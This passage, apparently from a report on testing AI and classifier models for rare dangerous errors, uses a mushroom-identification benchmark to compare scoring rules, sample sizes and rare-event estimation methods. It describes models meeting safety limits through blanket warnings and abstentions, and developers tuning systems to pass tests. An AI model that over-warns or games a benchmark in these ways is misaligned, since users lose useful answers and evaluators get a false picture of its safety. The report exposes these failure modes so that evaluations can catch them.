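| Poisonous called edible | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Edible called poisonous | 300 | 200 | 3,000 |
| Accuracy | 96.96% | 97.95% | 70.00% |
| Weighted sum at 100 to 1 | 700 | 700 | 3,000 |
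| Ceiling of 4 dangerous errors in 500 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Average cost of the worst 100 cases | 4.96 | 5.95 | 1.00 |

Models L and M tie under the weighted sum because Model M's 100 fewer false alarms exactly offset its one additional dangerous error. Model M fails under the ceiling, and it would still fail if it raised no false alarms.

Letting mild errors offset a severe one can be reasonable. If a poisoning is exactly 100 times as bad as a wasted meal, nobody should care which of the two models they get. Governments accept such trades when they evaluate safety rules. Under the US Department of Transportation's 2011 fractions, for example, about 333 minor injuries count as much as one death.

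But a benchmark also shapes what developers work on. Removing 100 false alarms may take only a small threshold change, while correcting the error on one rare poisonous look-alike may need new training data. A developer can then improve the sum without fixing the dangerous error. The sum also depends on a ratio that, for mushrooms, could reasonably be anywhere from 100 to several thousand, and Model M scores worse than Model L at any ratio above 100.

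Setting a ceiling of four dangerous errors in 500 is as much a value judgement as setting a weight of 100. A ceiling also doesn't reward further reductions in dangerous errors once a model passes, so Model L and Model N pass equally. The difference between passing with four errors and failing with five could easily be luck, so it is better to apply the ceiling to the upper confidence bound, the highest rate still compatible with the results, than to the observed rate.

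The worst-case average also puts Model L ahead of Model M, because only 96 of Model L's 300 false alarms fall within the worst 100 cases. But the result depends on how many cases the evaluator includes. Over the worst 1,000 cases, both models average 0.70 and tie again. Over the worst four, both average 100. A tail size that suits one model may be too large or too small for the next, so it is hard to set in advance.

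Reporting each type of error separately avoids all these choices and suits users who disagree, such as the bowel patients and professionals. A reader who cares mostly about poisoning can pick Model L, and one who cares mostly about wasted meals can pick Model M. But people want rankings, and if the organisers don't provide one, somebody else will probably sort the models by accuracy.

Maximum allowed rates seem best for the few errors that better performance elsewhere should never offset. A weighted sum can then rank the models that meet those limits, where flaws in the weighting matter less. The organisers should publish the separate error rates regardless.

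A panel can set only a few ceilings, because the number of possible pairs grows with roughly the square of the number of classes. A test with 55 species has 2,970 ordered pairs, too many for any panel to discuss. Grouping the classes helps. In Hartnett and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, it reduced 999,000 pairs to four weights.

### Overcaution can look like safety

Model N shows that a model can meet a limit on dangerous errors by warning too often. It makes no dangerous errors and has the best worst-case average, but it tells users to throw away almost a third of their edible mushrooms. A tool that ignored the photographs and warned about every mushroom would do equally well on both measures.

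Ferzana's robot study shows how this can happen in practice. The model used about one second of sensor data to predict whether the robot would fail within the next five seconds. Because the main simulation had no collisions, Ferzana ran another with weaker obstacle avoidance, in which 108 of 600 runs ended in a collision. These are the results for three ways of training the model:

| Training method | Collisions predicted | False-alarm rate | Cost of missed failures |
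|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects only for class size | 85.0% | 23.5% | 2,745 |
| Fixed costs of 1, 5 and 25 | 96.6% | 41.3% | 1,312 |
| Costs that also rise with speed, sensor noise and closeness to obstacles | 98.4% | 79.9% | 215 |

The last column leaves out false alarms, so a model that sounded the alarm constantly would get a perfect score of zero. By this measure, the third method is about six times as good as the second. If the false-alarm rates apply to all 60,114 test samples, the third method predicted about 24 more collision samples than the second but raised about 19,800 more false alarms. Counting the near-misses and detours it also caught, the third method has a lower weighted total of errors only if a false alarm's weight is below about 0.28, just over a quarter of a detour's.

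Ferzana also compared the two cost-based methods at the same false-alarm rate. In the main simulation, with both at about 33%, they caught 98.6% and 98.4% of the severe events, so nearly all the apparent advantage came from sounding the alarm more often. Ferzana recommends the fixed costs for most robots and the more cautious method only where a collision would be catastrophic compared with an interruption.

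Frequent false alarms can also make people less safe if they stop listening. In the collision test, more than four in five of the third method's alarms would be false even if it predicted every failure. If a tool catches 90% of dangers and users follow 95% of its warnings, it protects them from 85.5% of dangers. If a tool catches 99% of dangers but false alarms lead users to follow only 50% of its warnings, it protects them from 49.5%. These compliance rates are invented, and a benchmark that scores only a model's answers can't measure the real rates. If the robot stops automatically at every alarm, people can't ignore the alarms, but the robot may hardly move.

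Abstention can hide errors in a similar way. Suppose a model answers "unknown" for 400 of 500 poisonous mushrooms and calls two of the other 100 edible. It mistakes 0.4% of all the poisonous mushrooms for edible ones, but 2% of those it classified. A benchmark should report both rates, because the first is the right measure of harm, provided that users don't eat mushrooms the model can't identify, while the second is more useful for deciding whether to trust a definite answer.

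A second ceiling, on unhelpful answers about harmless cases, prevents most of these tricks. If a benchmark allows at most 475 false alarms on the 9,500 edible mushrooms (5%), Model L, with 300, passes both ceilings, and Model N, with 3,000, fails the second. This ceiling also catches blanket warnings in chatbots, if evaluators also ask about edible mushrooms and count every "don't eat this" as a warning. Abstentions on edible mushrooms must count towards the ceiling too, or a model could replace its false alarms with "unknown".

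A model may be unable to meet both ceilings. At 3,100 to 1, the best a photo app can do could be to warn about nearly every mushroom. Failing the second ceiling would mean that such an app can't usefully tell people what to eat, but it wouldn't make the app dangerous, and the app might still help people learn species names. The results should therefore show which ceiling a model failed.

### A specification for a mushroom benchmark

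The following rules would suit a test of apps and chatbots that advise people on wild mushrooms. The limits are proposals that a panel of foragers and poison specialists should review before the first test.

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Named pairs | Death cap, destroying angel, fool's funnel and brown roll-rim, each called edible |
| Pooled pair | Any other poisonous species called edible, using a list of species that the organisers keep secret |
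| Ceilings on danger | Upper 95% confidence bound of at most 1% for each named pair and 5% for the pooled pair |
| Ceiling on unhelpful answers | Upper 95% confidence bound of at most 20% of edible mushrooms, counting both false warnings and abstentions |
| Test cases | At least 300 specimens of each named species, 1,000 of other poisonous species and 2,000 edible ones, half of them look-alikes of poisonous species |
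| Abstention | Safe for a poisonous mushroom if the answer doesn't suggest eating it; unhelpful for an edible one |
| Ranking | Expected cost among the models that pass every ceiling, at 100, 1,000 and 4,000 wasted meals per poisoning |
| Results to publish | The full confusion matrix, the observed rate and upper bound for each pair, and the share of abstentions for each species |

Several photographs of the same mushroom count as one specimen. A model tested on 300 specimens can meet the 1% ceiling only if it makes no dangerous errors, while one tested on 1,000 can make up to four.

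Graders shouldn't know the true species. For each answer, they decide whether a person who followed it would eat the mushroom. An answer that names an edible species counts as calling the mushroom edible, unless it also tells the user not to eat it, in which case it counts as a warning.

Developers must fix their thresholds and prompts before the test and may submit only one version of each model, so they can't choose the luckiest of several attempts. The secret list makes it harder for developers to pass the test by adding a special rule for the four named species. The organisers should replace some of the photographs each year, because developers may otherwise train on them.

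To rank the models, the organisers should assume a stated share of poisonous mushrooms, such as 5%, and calculate each model's expected cost at all three ratios. If two models swap places between the ratios of 100 and 4,000, the organisers should not declare a winner and should report that the better choice depends on how the user weighs the errors.

Under these rules, even the cautious Model B from the start of this report would probably fail. Its observed rate of dangerous errors is exactly 1%, but the upper confidence bound is about 2.1%. The most accurate models in Quesma's September test, at around 12%, would fail by a wide margin if they gave users a species name without a warning. If every model fails, the organisers can still rank them by their rate of dangerous errors at the 20% limit on unhelpful answers, but shouldn't recommend any for deciding what to eat.

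## How many test cases does it take to bound a rare confusion rate?

An evaluator choosing a test size should start with the number of errors that people could tolerate in use. The expected number of errors is the error rate multiplied by the volume of use. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. If one answer in a million were a severe failure, users would receive more than 2,500 severe failures a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adds that failures too rare for developers to see in testing will still occur once the public uses a model.

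Suppose a mushroom app identifies 10 million photographs a year, and 50,000 of them (0.5%) show death caps. Suppose also that one in ten users who are told a death cap is edible eats it, and that the developers could tolerate at most five poisonings a year. The app can then call at most 50 death caps edible each year, a confusion rate of 0.1%. At this volume, the 1% ceiling suggested for a mushroom benchmark would allow 50 poisonings a year.

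### What a test without failures can show

If a model's true confusion rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits its formal treatment to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Under the exact formula, it takes 299 cases without a failure to show that the rate is below 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%.

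All of these cases must belong to the dangerous class. If death caps make up 0.5% of natural traffic, an evaluator would need about 599,000 ordinary photographs to find 2,995 of them. Collecting photographs of death caps directly takes much less work and still lets the evaluator measure the confusion rate, provided the photographs resemble the ones users take.

Small tests can only loosely bound a failure rate. Quesma used about 20 photographs of each species, so a model that never called a death cap edible in the test could still do so up to 14% of the time. Kaur gives the example of AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. If a model refuses them all, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. A model that fails on one request in 1,000 would pass the whole set 59% of the time.

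The 95% means that a model with a true confusion rate at or above the bound has at most a 5% chance of passing. It is not the probability that the model is safe. If 100 models take a test of 2,995 cases, ten of them might never fail, while the other 90 have a true rate of exactly 0.1%. All ten pass, along with four or five of the others by luck, so nearly a third of the models that pass have a true rate of 0.1%.

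Kaur therefore also asks how far a result should shift the odds between two possible failure rates. Finding no failures in 520 requests multiplies the odds in favor of a 0.5% rate over a 1% rate by about 14, but it multiplies the odds in favor of 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3.

The size of this shift depends partly on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. The regulator then needs a shift of 100 to 1. That takes 915 clean cases to distinguish a confusion rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, and 9,204 to distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%.

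Engineers have long used tests that allow no failures. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) applies the method to classifiers and considers the possibility that developers have tuned a system to pass. Like the mushroom benchmark, such a test needs a limit on false alarms.

### When the test finds a failure

A test with one or more failures still gives an upper bound on the confusion rate. The bound is the rate at which there is a 5% chance of seeing that many failures or fewer. Statisticians call this the exact, or Clopper-Pearson, bound.

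| Failures found | Approximate upper bound | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 628 | 6,294 |

A larger test that allows a few failures is less likely to reject a good model. A model with a true rate of 0.03% is well within a limit of 0.1%, but it has only a 41% chance of completing 2,995 cases without a failure, compared with a 71% chance of failing no more than twice in 6,294 cases.

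The evaluator has to choose the test size in advance. Suppose a model fails once in 2,995 cases, and the evaluator extends the test to 4,742 cases to try to pass it under the second row. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would then have two chances to pass, and its probability of passing would rise from 5% to nearly 8%.

Measuring a rate takes many more cases than showing that it is below a limit. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* recommends Doddington's rule of 30, which requires at least 30 observed errors for a reasonable estimate. At a rate of 0.1%, that means about 30,000 cases.

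### Many confusion pairs at once

A test with FungiCLEF's 1,604 species has 1,604 × 1,603 = 2,571,212 ordered confusion pairs. If an evaluator calculates a separate 95% bound for each of 100 pairs, some of the bounds will probably be too low by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% risk among the pairs, so each bound has a 0.05% chance of being too low. Because −ln 0.0005 is about 7.6, the bound for a pair with no failures rises from 3/n to 7.6/n.

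Naming 100 pairs in advance therefore multiplies the number of cases needed per true class by only about 2.5. A joint bound on all 2.6 million pairs would be about 17.8/n, or six times the bound for one pair. Finding enough mushrooms would be the hard part, because showing that every pair has a confusion rate below 0.1% would take about 17,750 specimens of each species, or more than 28 million in total.

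Pairs with the same true class can share test cases, since one photograph of a death cap tests for confusion with every other species. If the list of 100 pairs each of five poisonous species with each of 20 edible ones, the evaluator needs about 7,600 specimens of each poisonous species, or 38,000 altogether.

Pooling the wrong answers requires even fewer test cases. If the evaluator counts any of the 20 edible names as the same kind of failure, there are only five rates to bound instead of 100. With no failures, each pooled rate is below about 4.6/n. A pair's rate can't exceed the rate of its pool, so this bound also holds for all 100 pairs. Separate bounds are useful mainly when some wrong answers are much more harmful than others.

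A list of named pairs leaves out failures that nobody thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) calculates an upper bound on the total probability of all unseen failure modes. The Good–Turing estimate, a simple estimate of this total, is the number of failure modes seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. If 3,000 sessions reveal 30 failure modes that each occur once, about 1% of future sessions should contain a new one. The paper's bound stays valid no matter when the evaluator stops, so extending a test doesn't weaken it. But the total includes both trivial and deadly failures, and 1% is far too high if the tolerable rate is one in a million.

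### How many cases does it take to compare two models?

Telling two small rates apart takes more cases than showing that one of them is below a limit. If each model gets its own independent sample, the number of cases per model is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits to 5% the risk of declaring a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real one. For rates of 0.2% and 0.1%, each model needs about 23,500 cases. The weaker model would make about 47 errors and the better one about 23.

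Higher confusion rates take fewer cases to measure, but still more than many benchmarks have. Kaur calculates that distinguishing a 1% rate from a 0.5% rate takes 4,670 cases per model, and that a 520-request benchmark has only a 23% chance of detecting the difference. The Swedish mammography trial also had too few events to show whether AI reduced interval cancers.

Testing both models on the same cases can reduce the number needed, because only the cases on which they differ affect the comparison. The reduction is greatest when the weaker model fails every case the better one fails, plus some others. About 7,900 shared cases would then be enough to distinguish a confusion rate of 0.2% from one of 0.1%. If the models' errors are unrelated, sharing cases hardly helps.

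### Duplicates, wrong labels and unfamiliar cases

All these calculations assume independent cases. Ten photographs of one death cap provide less evidence than single photographs of ten death caps, because a model that misjudges one photograph will probably misjudge the others. With m photographs of each mushroom and a correlation of ρ between their results, a common approximation is

effective number of cases = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

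For 3,000 photographs of 300 mushrooms and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of test cases is about 545. The upper bound after a test with no confusions is therefore about 0.55% instead of 0.1%. Kaur warns that this is only a rough guide and recommends also reporting a bound from a statistical model that represents the groups directly.

Kaur also shows that a published result can leave the unit of counting unclear. In the model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but the card doesn't include the number of harmful responses. A reader can estimate the share of prompts that lead to a harmful response, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which matters more to users. Across nine public safety documents, Kaur found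 only one result with exact numbers of both failures and cases, and none with the information needed to correct for related cases.

Wrong reference labels can make a rare confusion look much more common than it is. Suppose 15 of 3,000 photographs labelled "death cap" actually show edible mushrooms. A perfect model would call those 15 edible and appear to have a confusion rate of 0.5%, with an upper bound of about 0.77%, so it could not pass a limit of 0.1%. Experts would need little time to recheck the 15 apparent failures, which is the kind of check the panel made in Vasudevan and colleagues' ImageNet review.

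Rechecking only the failures can make the model look better but never worse. Some death caps may be labelled "grisette" because the labeller mistook them for grisettes, and the model may make the same mistake. The test would then count a deadly mistake as a correct answer. To find these cases, experts would also have to check a sample of the apparent successes, especially those labelled as edible look-alikes.

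The correct label for a test case sometimes depends on an event that never happened. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a monitor that brakes a self-driving car when it detects danger. If the car brakes and nobody gets hurt, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. Evaluators have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, so the label is only as reliable as the simulation.

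Even a very large test can fail to bound the confusion rate if its cases differ from those in real use. Suppose 10% of users photograph very young death caps, which look different from mature ones, and the test contains only mature ones. After 2,995 cases without a confusion, the rate for mature death caps is below 0.1%, but the rate for all death caps could still be as high as 10%. To support an overall limit of 0.1% without further assumptions, the test would have to leave out less than 0.1% of the cases in real use.

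Kaur measured the gap between tests and ordinary use by comparing two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The benchmark requests were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the real messages. This is partly by design, since the benchmark requests are meant to imitate attackers and most real users aren't attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could show whether the imitation is accurate.

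### Why testers can't demonstrate one failure in a billion hours

Engineers ran into these limits long before modern AI. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer whose chance of failing on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. Such a computer would run about 10 billion hours between failures, so testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see it fail. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and one failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

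Butler and Finelli also considered whether testers could fix each bug as they found it and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to below 0.1% over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Heavy use can justify a limit as strict as one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They also show that if we have no prior knowledge of a system and it runs for some period without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another period of the same length before it fails. We would therefore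 need a billion hours of failure-free testing to have even odds that the system will run for another billion hours without failing.

A photo classifier is much easier to test than a flight computer because its tests don't have to run in real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a month could be tested to the same standard in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. Evaluators can also run thousands of photographs through a mushroom app in an afternoon, but they still need photographs of thousands of different death caps with reliable labels. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini observed a similar change in software testing, where faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible and so made doubts about the test equipment and the reference answers more important. They also explained that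 the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the available evidence, and that they had not set a fixed limit, as was commonly believed.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same calculations to self-driving cars in 2016. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The times below are for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour:

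| Aim | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Show with 95% confidence that the death rate is no higher than for human drivers, if nobody dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Estimate a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Show that the death rate is 20% lower, with 80% power | 11 billion | about 500 years |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't establish the safety of self-driving cars by test driving alone before releasing them. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so showing that the injury rate is no higher than for human drivers would take only 3.9 million injury-free miles, or about two months.

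A larger fleet shortens the test but doesn't reduce the number of miles required. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, a critic of the 400-year figure pointed out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. At that pace, 275 million miles would take just over five months. The criticism of the timescale is fair, but a fleet that large would probably already be in public use, exposing people to the risk while the evidence accumulated. In the same discussion, Jones (2025) quotes Strigini, who defended the conclusion for anyone whose only evidence is accident-free driving. The argument assumes that the car and the conditions stay the same, so a major software update could make the earlier miles much less informative.

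### Can earlier evidence replace some of the testing?

Evaluators usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian methods can take that into account. Conservative Bayesian inference, as used by Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, requires a limited statement of prior belief, such as 90% confidence that a car is at least 100 times as safe as a human driver. Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

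For a test without failures, this worst case assumes that the car either exactly meets the goal of being 100 times as safe as a human driver or is very slightly worse than one. A prior confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 in favor of the goal, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so the test only has to roughly double the odds. That takes 69 million miles without a death. With 10% prior confidence, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the test has to multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million lies between the two.

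The same calculation works for the death cap. Suppose the goal is a confusion rate of 0.001%, and the evaluator wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%:

| Prior confidence that the model meets the goal | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 755 |
| 50% | 2,973 |
| 10% | 5,191 |

An evaluator who starts out 50% confident that the confusion rate is below the bound needs almost as many test cases as the rule of three requires. One who starts out 90% confident needs only a quarter as many, so the source of that confidence matters a great deal.

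Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simulations or from a simple safety system that engineers can verify separately, such as one that only brings the car to a stop. A mushroom app might have a comparable safeguard if it attached the same warning to every answer, since developers could check the code that adds the warning. Checking code in this way would not verify a neural network that recognises death caps.

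A developer's track record is weaker evidence than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known, the next attempt should be expected to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, which would justify the first row of the table only if all ten earlier models were known to have confusion rates below 0.001%. Showing that by testing would take about 300,000 clean cases for each model. The new model would also have to be similar enough to the old ones for their record to apply.

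Zhao and colleagues' method can require more miles than standard methods once failures occur. After one death, it requires 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles, even with 90% prior confidence. A standard Bayesian calculation that treats all death rates as equally likely beforehand requires 1.15 billion.

Updating a system also weakens the evidence from its earlier tests. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, and its developers then update the software. If they are 99% sure that the new version is at least as safe, it needs another 19 million miles without a death to support the original claim. If they are only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than the first version did. This is because the calculation for the first version assumed 90% confidence that it met the ambitious goal, while the calculation for the second assumes only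 that it is probably no worse than the first. Developers of AI models face the same problem when they retrain a model and want to reuse its old test results.

Bayesian methods can also allow for doubts about whether test results are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when an assessor has such doubts, observing some failures can let confidence approach certainty in the long run. This is probably because the pattern of failures indicates how closely the results are related, while an unbroken run of successes could mean either that the system is reliable or that the tests resemble each other.

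The conclusion can also depend on how detailed the failure records are. Salako and Muhammad consider an assessor who is 90% confident that a classifier's total error rate is very low but has no firm view about how the errors divide into misses and false alarms. The classifier then misses one danger. On the most sceptical view that fits the assessor's beliefs, a classifier with a very low error rate would make no errors except false alarms, so the miss proves that this one's error rate isn't very low. The assessor's confidence drops to zero, and no number of later successes can restore it.

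If the log records only "one failure", the assessor can't draw that conclusion, and enough clean cases will restore confidence. The less detailed log supports a more favorable claim about the same classifier, which Salako and Muhammad call dangerously optimistic. An assessor with the detailed log can avoid the collapse in confidence by showing, from earlier tests or similar classifiers, that even a good classifier makes some errors of each kind. For a confusion pair, this requires recording both the true class and the wrong answer from the earliest tests onward.

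## Can rare confusions be estimated with fewer tests?

In an ordinary test of a rare confusion, the model gets nearly every case right. Evaluators can use fewer cases by testing more heavily where they expect failures and then correcting the result for that imbalance. To make this correction, they need to know how much more common each kind of case is in the test than in real use.

### Oversampling the dangerous cases

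An enriched test set contains far more dangerous cases and look-alikes than users would meet. The evaluator divides real use into groups, or strata, tests each group separately and weights its error rate by its share of real use:

estimated rate = W₁ × p₁ + W₂ × p₂ + …

The squared standard error of the estimate is the sum of W² × p × (1 − p) / n over the groups, where W is a group's share of real use, p is its error rate in the test, and n is the number of cases tested in that group.

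Suppose users of an app photograph only death caps, edible look-alikes and other edible mushrooms, and the evaluator tests 1,000 of each:

| Error | Group's share of use | Errors in 1,000 | Share of all photographs in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death cap called edible | 0.5% | 20 | 0.01% |
| Edible look-alike called poisonous | 9.5% | 100 | 0.95% |
| Other edible mushroom called poisonous | 90% | 5 | 0.45% |

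The error rate in use is therefore about 1.4%. Dividing the 125 errors by the 3,000 test cases would give 4.2%, three times too high. The dangerous error affects one photograph in 10,000, with a standard error about a fifth of that rate. Random sampling would need about 200,000 photographs to be as precise. A random sample of 3,000 would include about 15 death caps and probably no dangerous errors.

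The weights have to be estimated separately, because testing more death caps doesn't show how often users photograph them. Experts could identify the mushrooms in 10,000 randomly chosen user photographs to estimate each group's share. If they found 50 death caps, the estimated share would have a relative error of about 14%.

Dividing the death caps into smaller groups saves much less. Say 90% of death cap photographs show mature specimens with a confusion rate of 0.1%, 8% show very young ones with a rate of 2%, and 2% show damaged ones with a rate of 5%. The overall rate is 0.35%. These are the standard errors for 3,000 photographs:

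- in natural proportions: 0.107 percentage points
- 1,000 from each group: 0.098 points
- the best possible split, about 1,940 mature, 760 young and 300 damaged: 0.080 points

The best split saves less than half of the cases, since a test in natural proportions would need about 5,300 photographs to match it. The split also requires a good guess at the error rates in advance, because the ideal number of cases in each group is proportional to W × √(p × (1 − p)), where W is the group's natural share of cases and p is its error rate. The mature specimens limit the savings because, even if the model never fails on them, the evaluator needs to test about 2,700 to show that they add less than 0.1 percentage points to the overall error rate.

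### Why a collection of hard cases doesn't give a rate

Many safety tests consist of cases chosen for their difficulty, so their results alone don't show how often a model will fail in use. For example, a new model might call 50 out of 500 death cap photographs edible, when all 500 were chosen because they had fooled last year's models. If photographs like these make up 1% of users' death cap photographs, the new model's failures on them add 0.1 percentage points to its confusion rate. If they make up one in 100,000, the failures add 0.0001 points.

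*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about automated red teaming, where a program searches for prompts that make a model misbehave. The search finds severe failures, but it also changes the mix of prompts, so the results don't show how likely a failure is under any mix chosen independently of the search.

Hard cases can also distort comparisons between models. The collection contains only photographs that last year's models fail on, so almost any new model looks like an improvement, even if it has new weaknesses elsewhere.

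The evaluator can avoid both problems by recording how likely each case was to enter the test. For example, the evaluator can take a random sample of user photographs, have a program rate their difficulty, and keep all the hard ones but only a random one in 50 of the easy ones. Each easy photograph kept then counts 50 times in the estimate.

### Importance sampling and the failures it can miss

Importance sampling applies this idea to individual cases instead of groups. Let p(x) be the probability of case x in real use and q(x) its probability in the test. After n draws from the test distribution, the estimate is

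estimated rate = (1/n) × sum of [p(x) / q(x)] over the cases where the model failed

If a case is 50 times as likely in the test as in use, a failure on it counts as a fiftieth of a failure. The main condition is that the test distribution gives some probability to everything that can happen in use (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*).

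The best test distribution would contain only failures, in their natural proportions. Every draw would have a weight equal to the failure rate, so a single draw would give the exact rate. Evaluators can only approximate this distribution, because sampling from it would require already knowing where all the failures are. An approximation can be badly wrong without any sign in the results.

Suppose a model has two kinds of failure. One affects 0.01% of cases in use, and the test distribution samples it heavily. The other affects 0.1% of cases in use, but nobody anticipated it, so each test draw has only a one-in-a-million chance of including it. With 10,000 draws per test, about 99 tests in 100 would include no failures of the second kind and would give an estimate of about 0.01%, probably with a small standard error. In the remaining test, a single failure of the second kind would get a weight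 of 1,000 and raise the estimate to about 10%. The average over many such tests is correct, at 0.11%, so statisticians call the estimate unbiased. But an evaluator who runs only one test would almost certainly report about one-eleventh of the true rate.

Active testing means using the results so far to decide which case to label next. It suits problems where cases are plentiful but expert labels are expensive. Suppose an app has called 100,000 photographs edible, and experts have time to check 1,000 of them. A second model marks 2,000 as suspicious, and the evaluator devotes half the checks to those. If q is the probability that a given photograph is the next one checked, and photographs can come up more than once, then

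estimated rate = (1/checks) × sum of [1 / (100,000 × q)] over the errors found

An error on a suspicious photograph counts as 0.04 and an error on any other as 1.96. If the experts find 25 poisonous mushrooms among the suspicious photographs and none among the rest, the estimate is 0.1%, or about 100 poisonous mushrooms in the whole collection. Checking 1,000 photographs at random would probably have turned up only one or two. If most of the early finds have greenish caps, the evaluator can raise q for greenish caps from then on. The estimate stays unbiased as long as the evaluator sets each q before checking the photograph and every photograph still has some chance of being selected.

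The experts also checked about 500 of the 98,000 photographs outside the suspicious group and found no errors. By the rule of three, up to 0.6% of the 98,000, or nearly 590 photographs, could still show poisonous mushrooms. The upper bound for the whole collection is therefore several times the estimate, and only more checks in the apparently safe group would lower it. An evaluator who wants a bound as well as an estimate should reserve much of the budget for that group.

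### Splitting one rare event into several common ones

Multilevel splitting needs a score that rises as a case gets closer to failure, such as a toxicity rating for a piece of text. The evaluator sets a series of increasing levels, L₁, L₂ and so on, with failure at the last one. The probability of failure is then a product:

P(failure) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂, given score ≥ L₁) × …

A probability of 1 in 100,000 can become five steps of 1 in 10. A program carries them out as follows:

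1. Draw a batch of cases and keep the tenth with the highest scores.
2. Copy the survivors and alter the copies at random, rejecting any change that drops a case below the current level.
3. Keep the top tenth of the new batch, and repeat until the cases reach the failure level.

Splitting can estimate a probability of 1 in 100,000 with about 440 times fewer draws than plain sampling. With plain sampling, the squared relative error is (1 − p) / (n × p), so a relative error of 10% takes about 10 million draws. With splitting, the squared relative errors of the steps add up. If each of five steps has a probability of 0.1 and uses n draws, each contributes 0.9 / (n × 0.1) = 9/n, for a total of 45/n. A relative error of 10% then takes 4,500 draws per step, or 22,500 altogether.

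That figure assumes that each step starts with independent draws from the cases that passed the previous level. In practice the new cases are altered copies of a few survivors, so they resemble each other and provide less information. The calculation also assumes that the score gives early warning of failure. If a model fails suddenly, from cases with ordinary scores, the program will discard most of the dangerous cases at the first step.

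Splitting also requires new cases on demand. A simulator or a language model can generate them, but a photographer can't take a photo of a death cap that is slightly more confusing than the last one. An image generator could supply the pictures for a mushroom app, but the result would then be the failure rate on generated pictures. The need for new cases is probably why recent work on these methods has concentrated on language models.

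### How well do the methods work on small language models?

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods on rare events whose probabilities they had already measured. They used three very small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight simple ways of generating random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. In each rare event, the model ranked one particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next. They measured the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model, and selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method then had only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for most of these events to occur even once in plain sampling.

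Researchers compared two ways to estimate how often a model produces a rare target token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then weights them back to their natural frequency. Activation extrapolation examines the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and estimates how often activations would reach the region that produces the token. The better of its two versions splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

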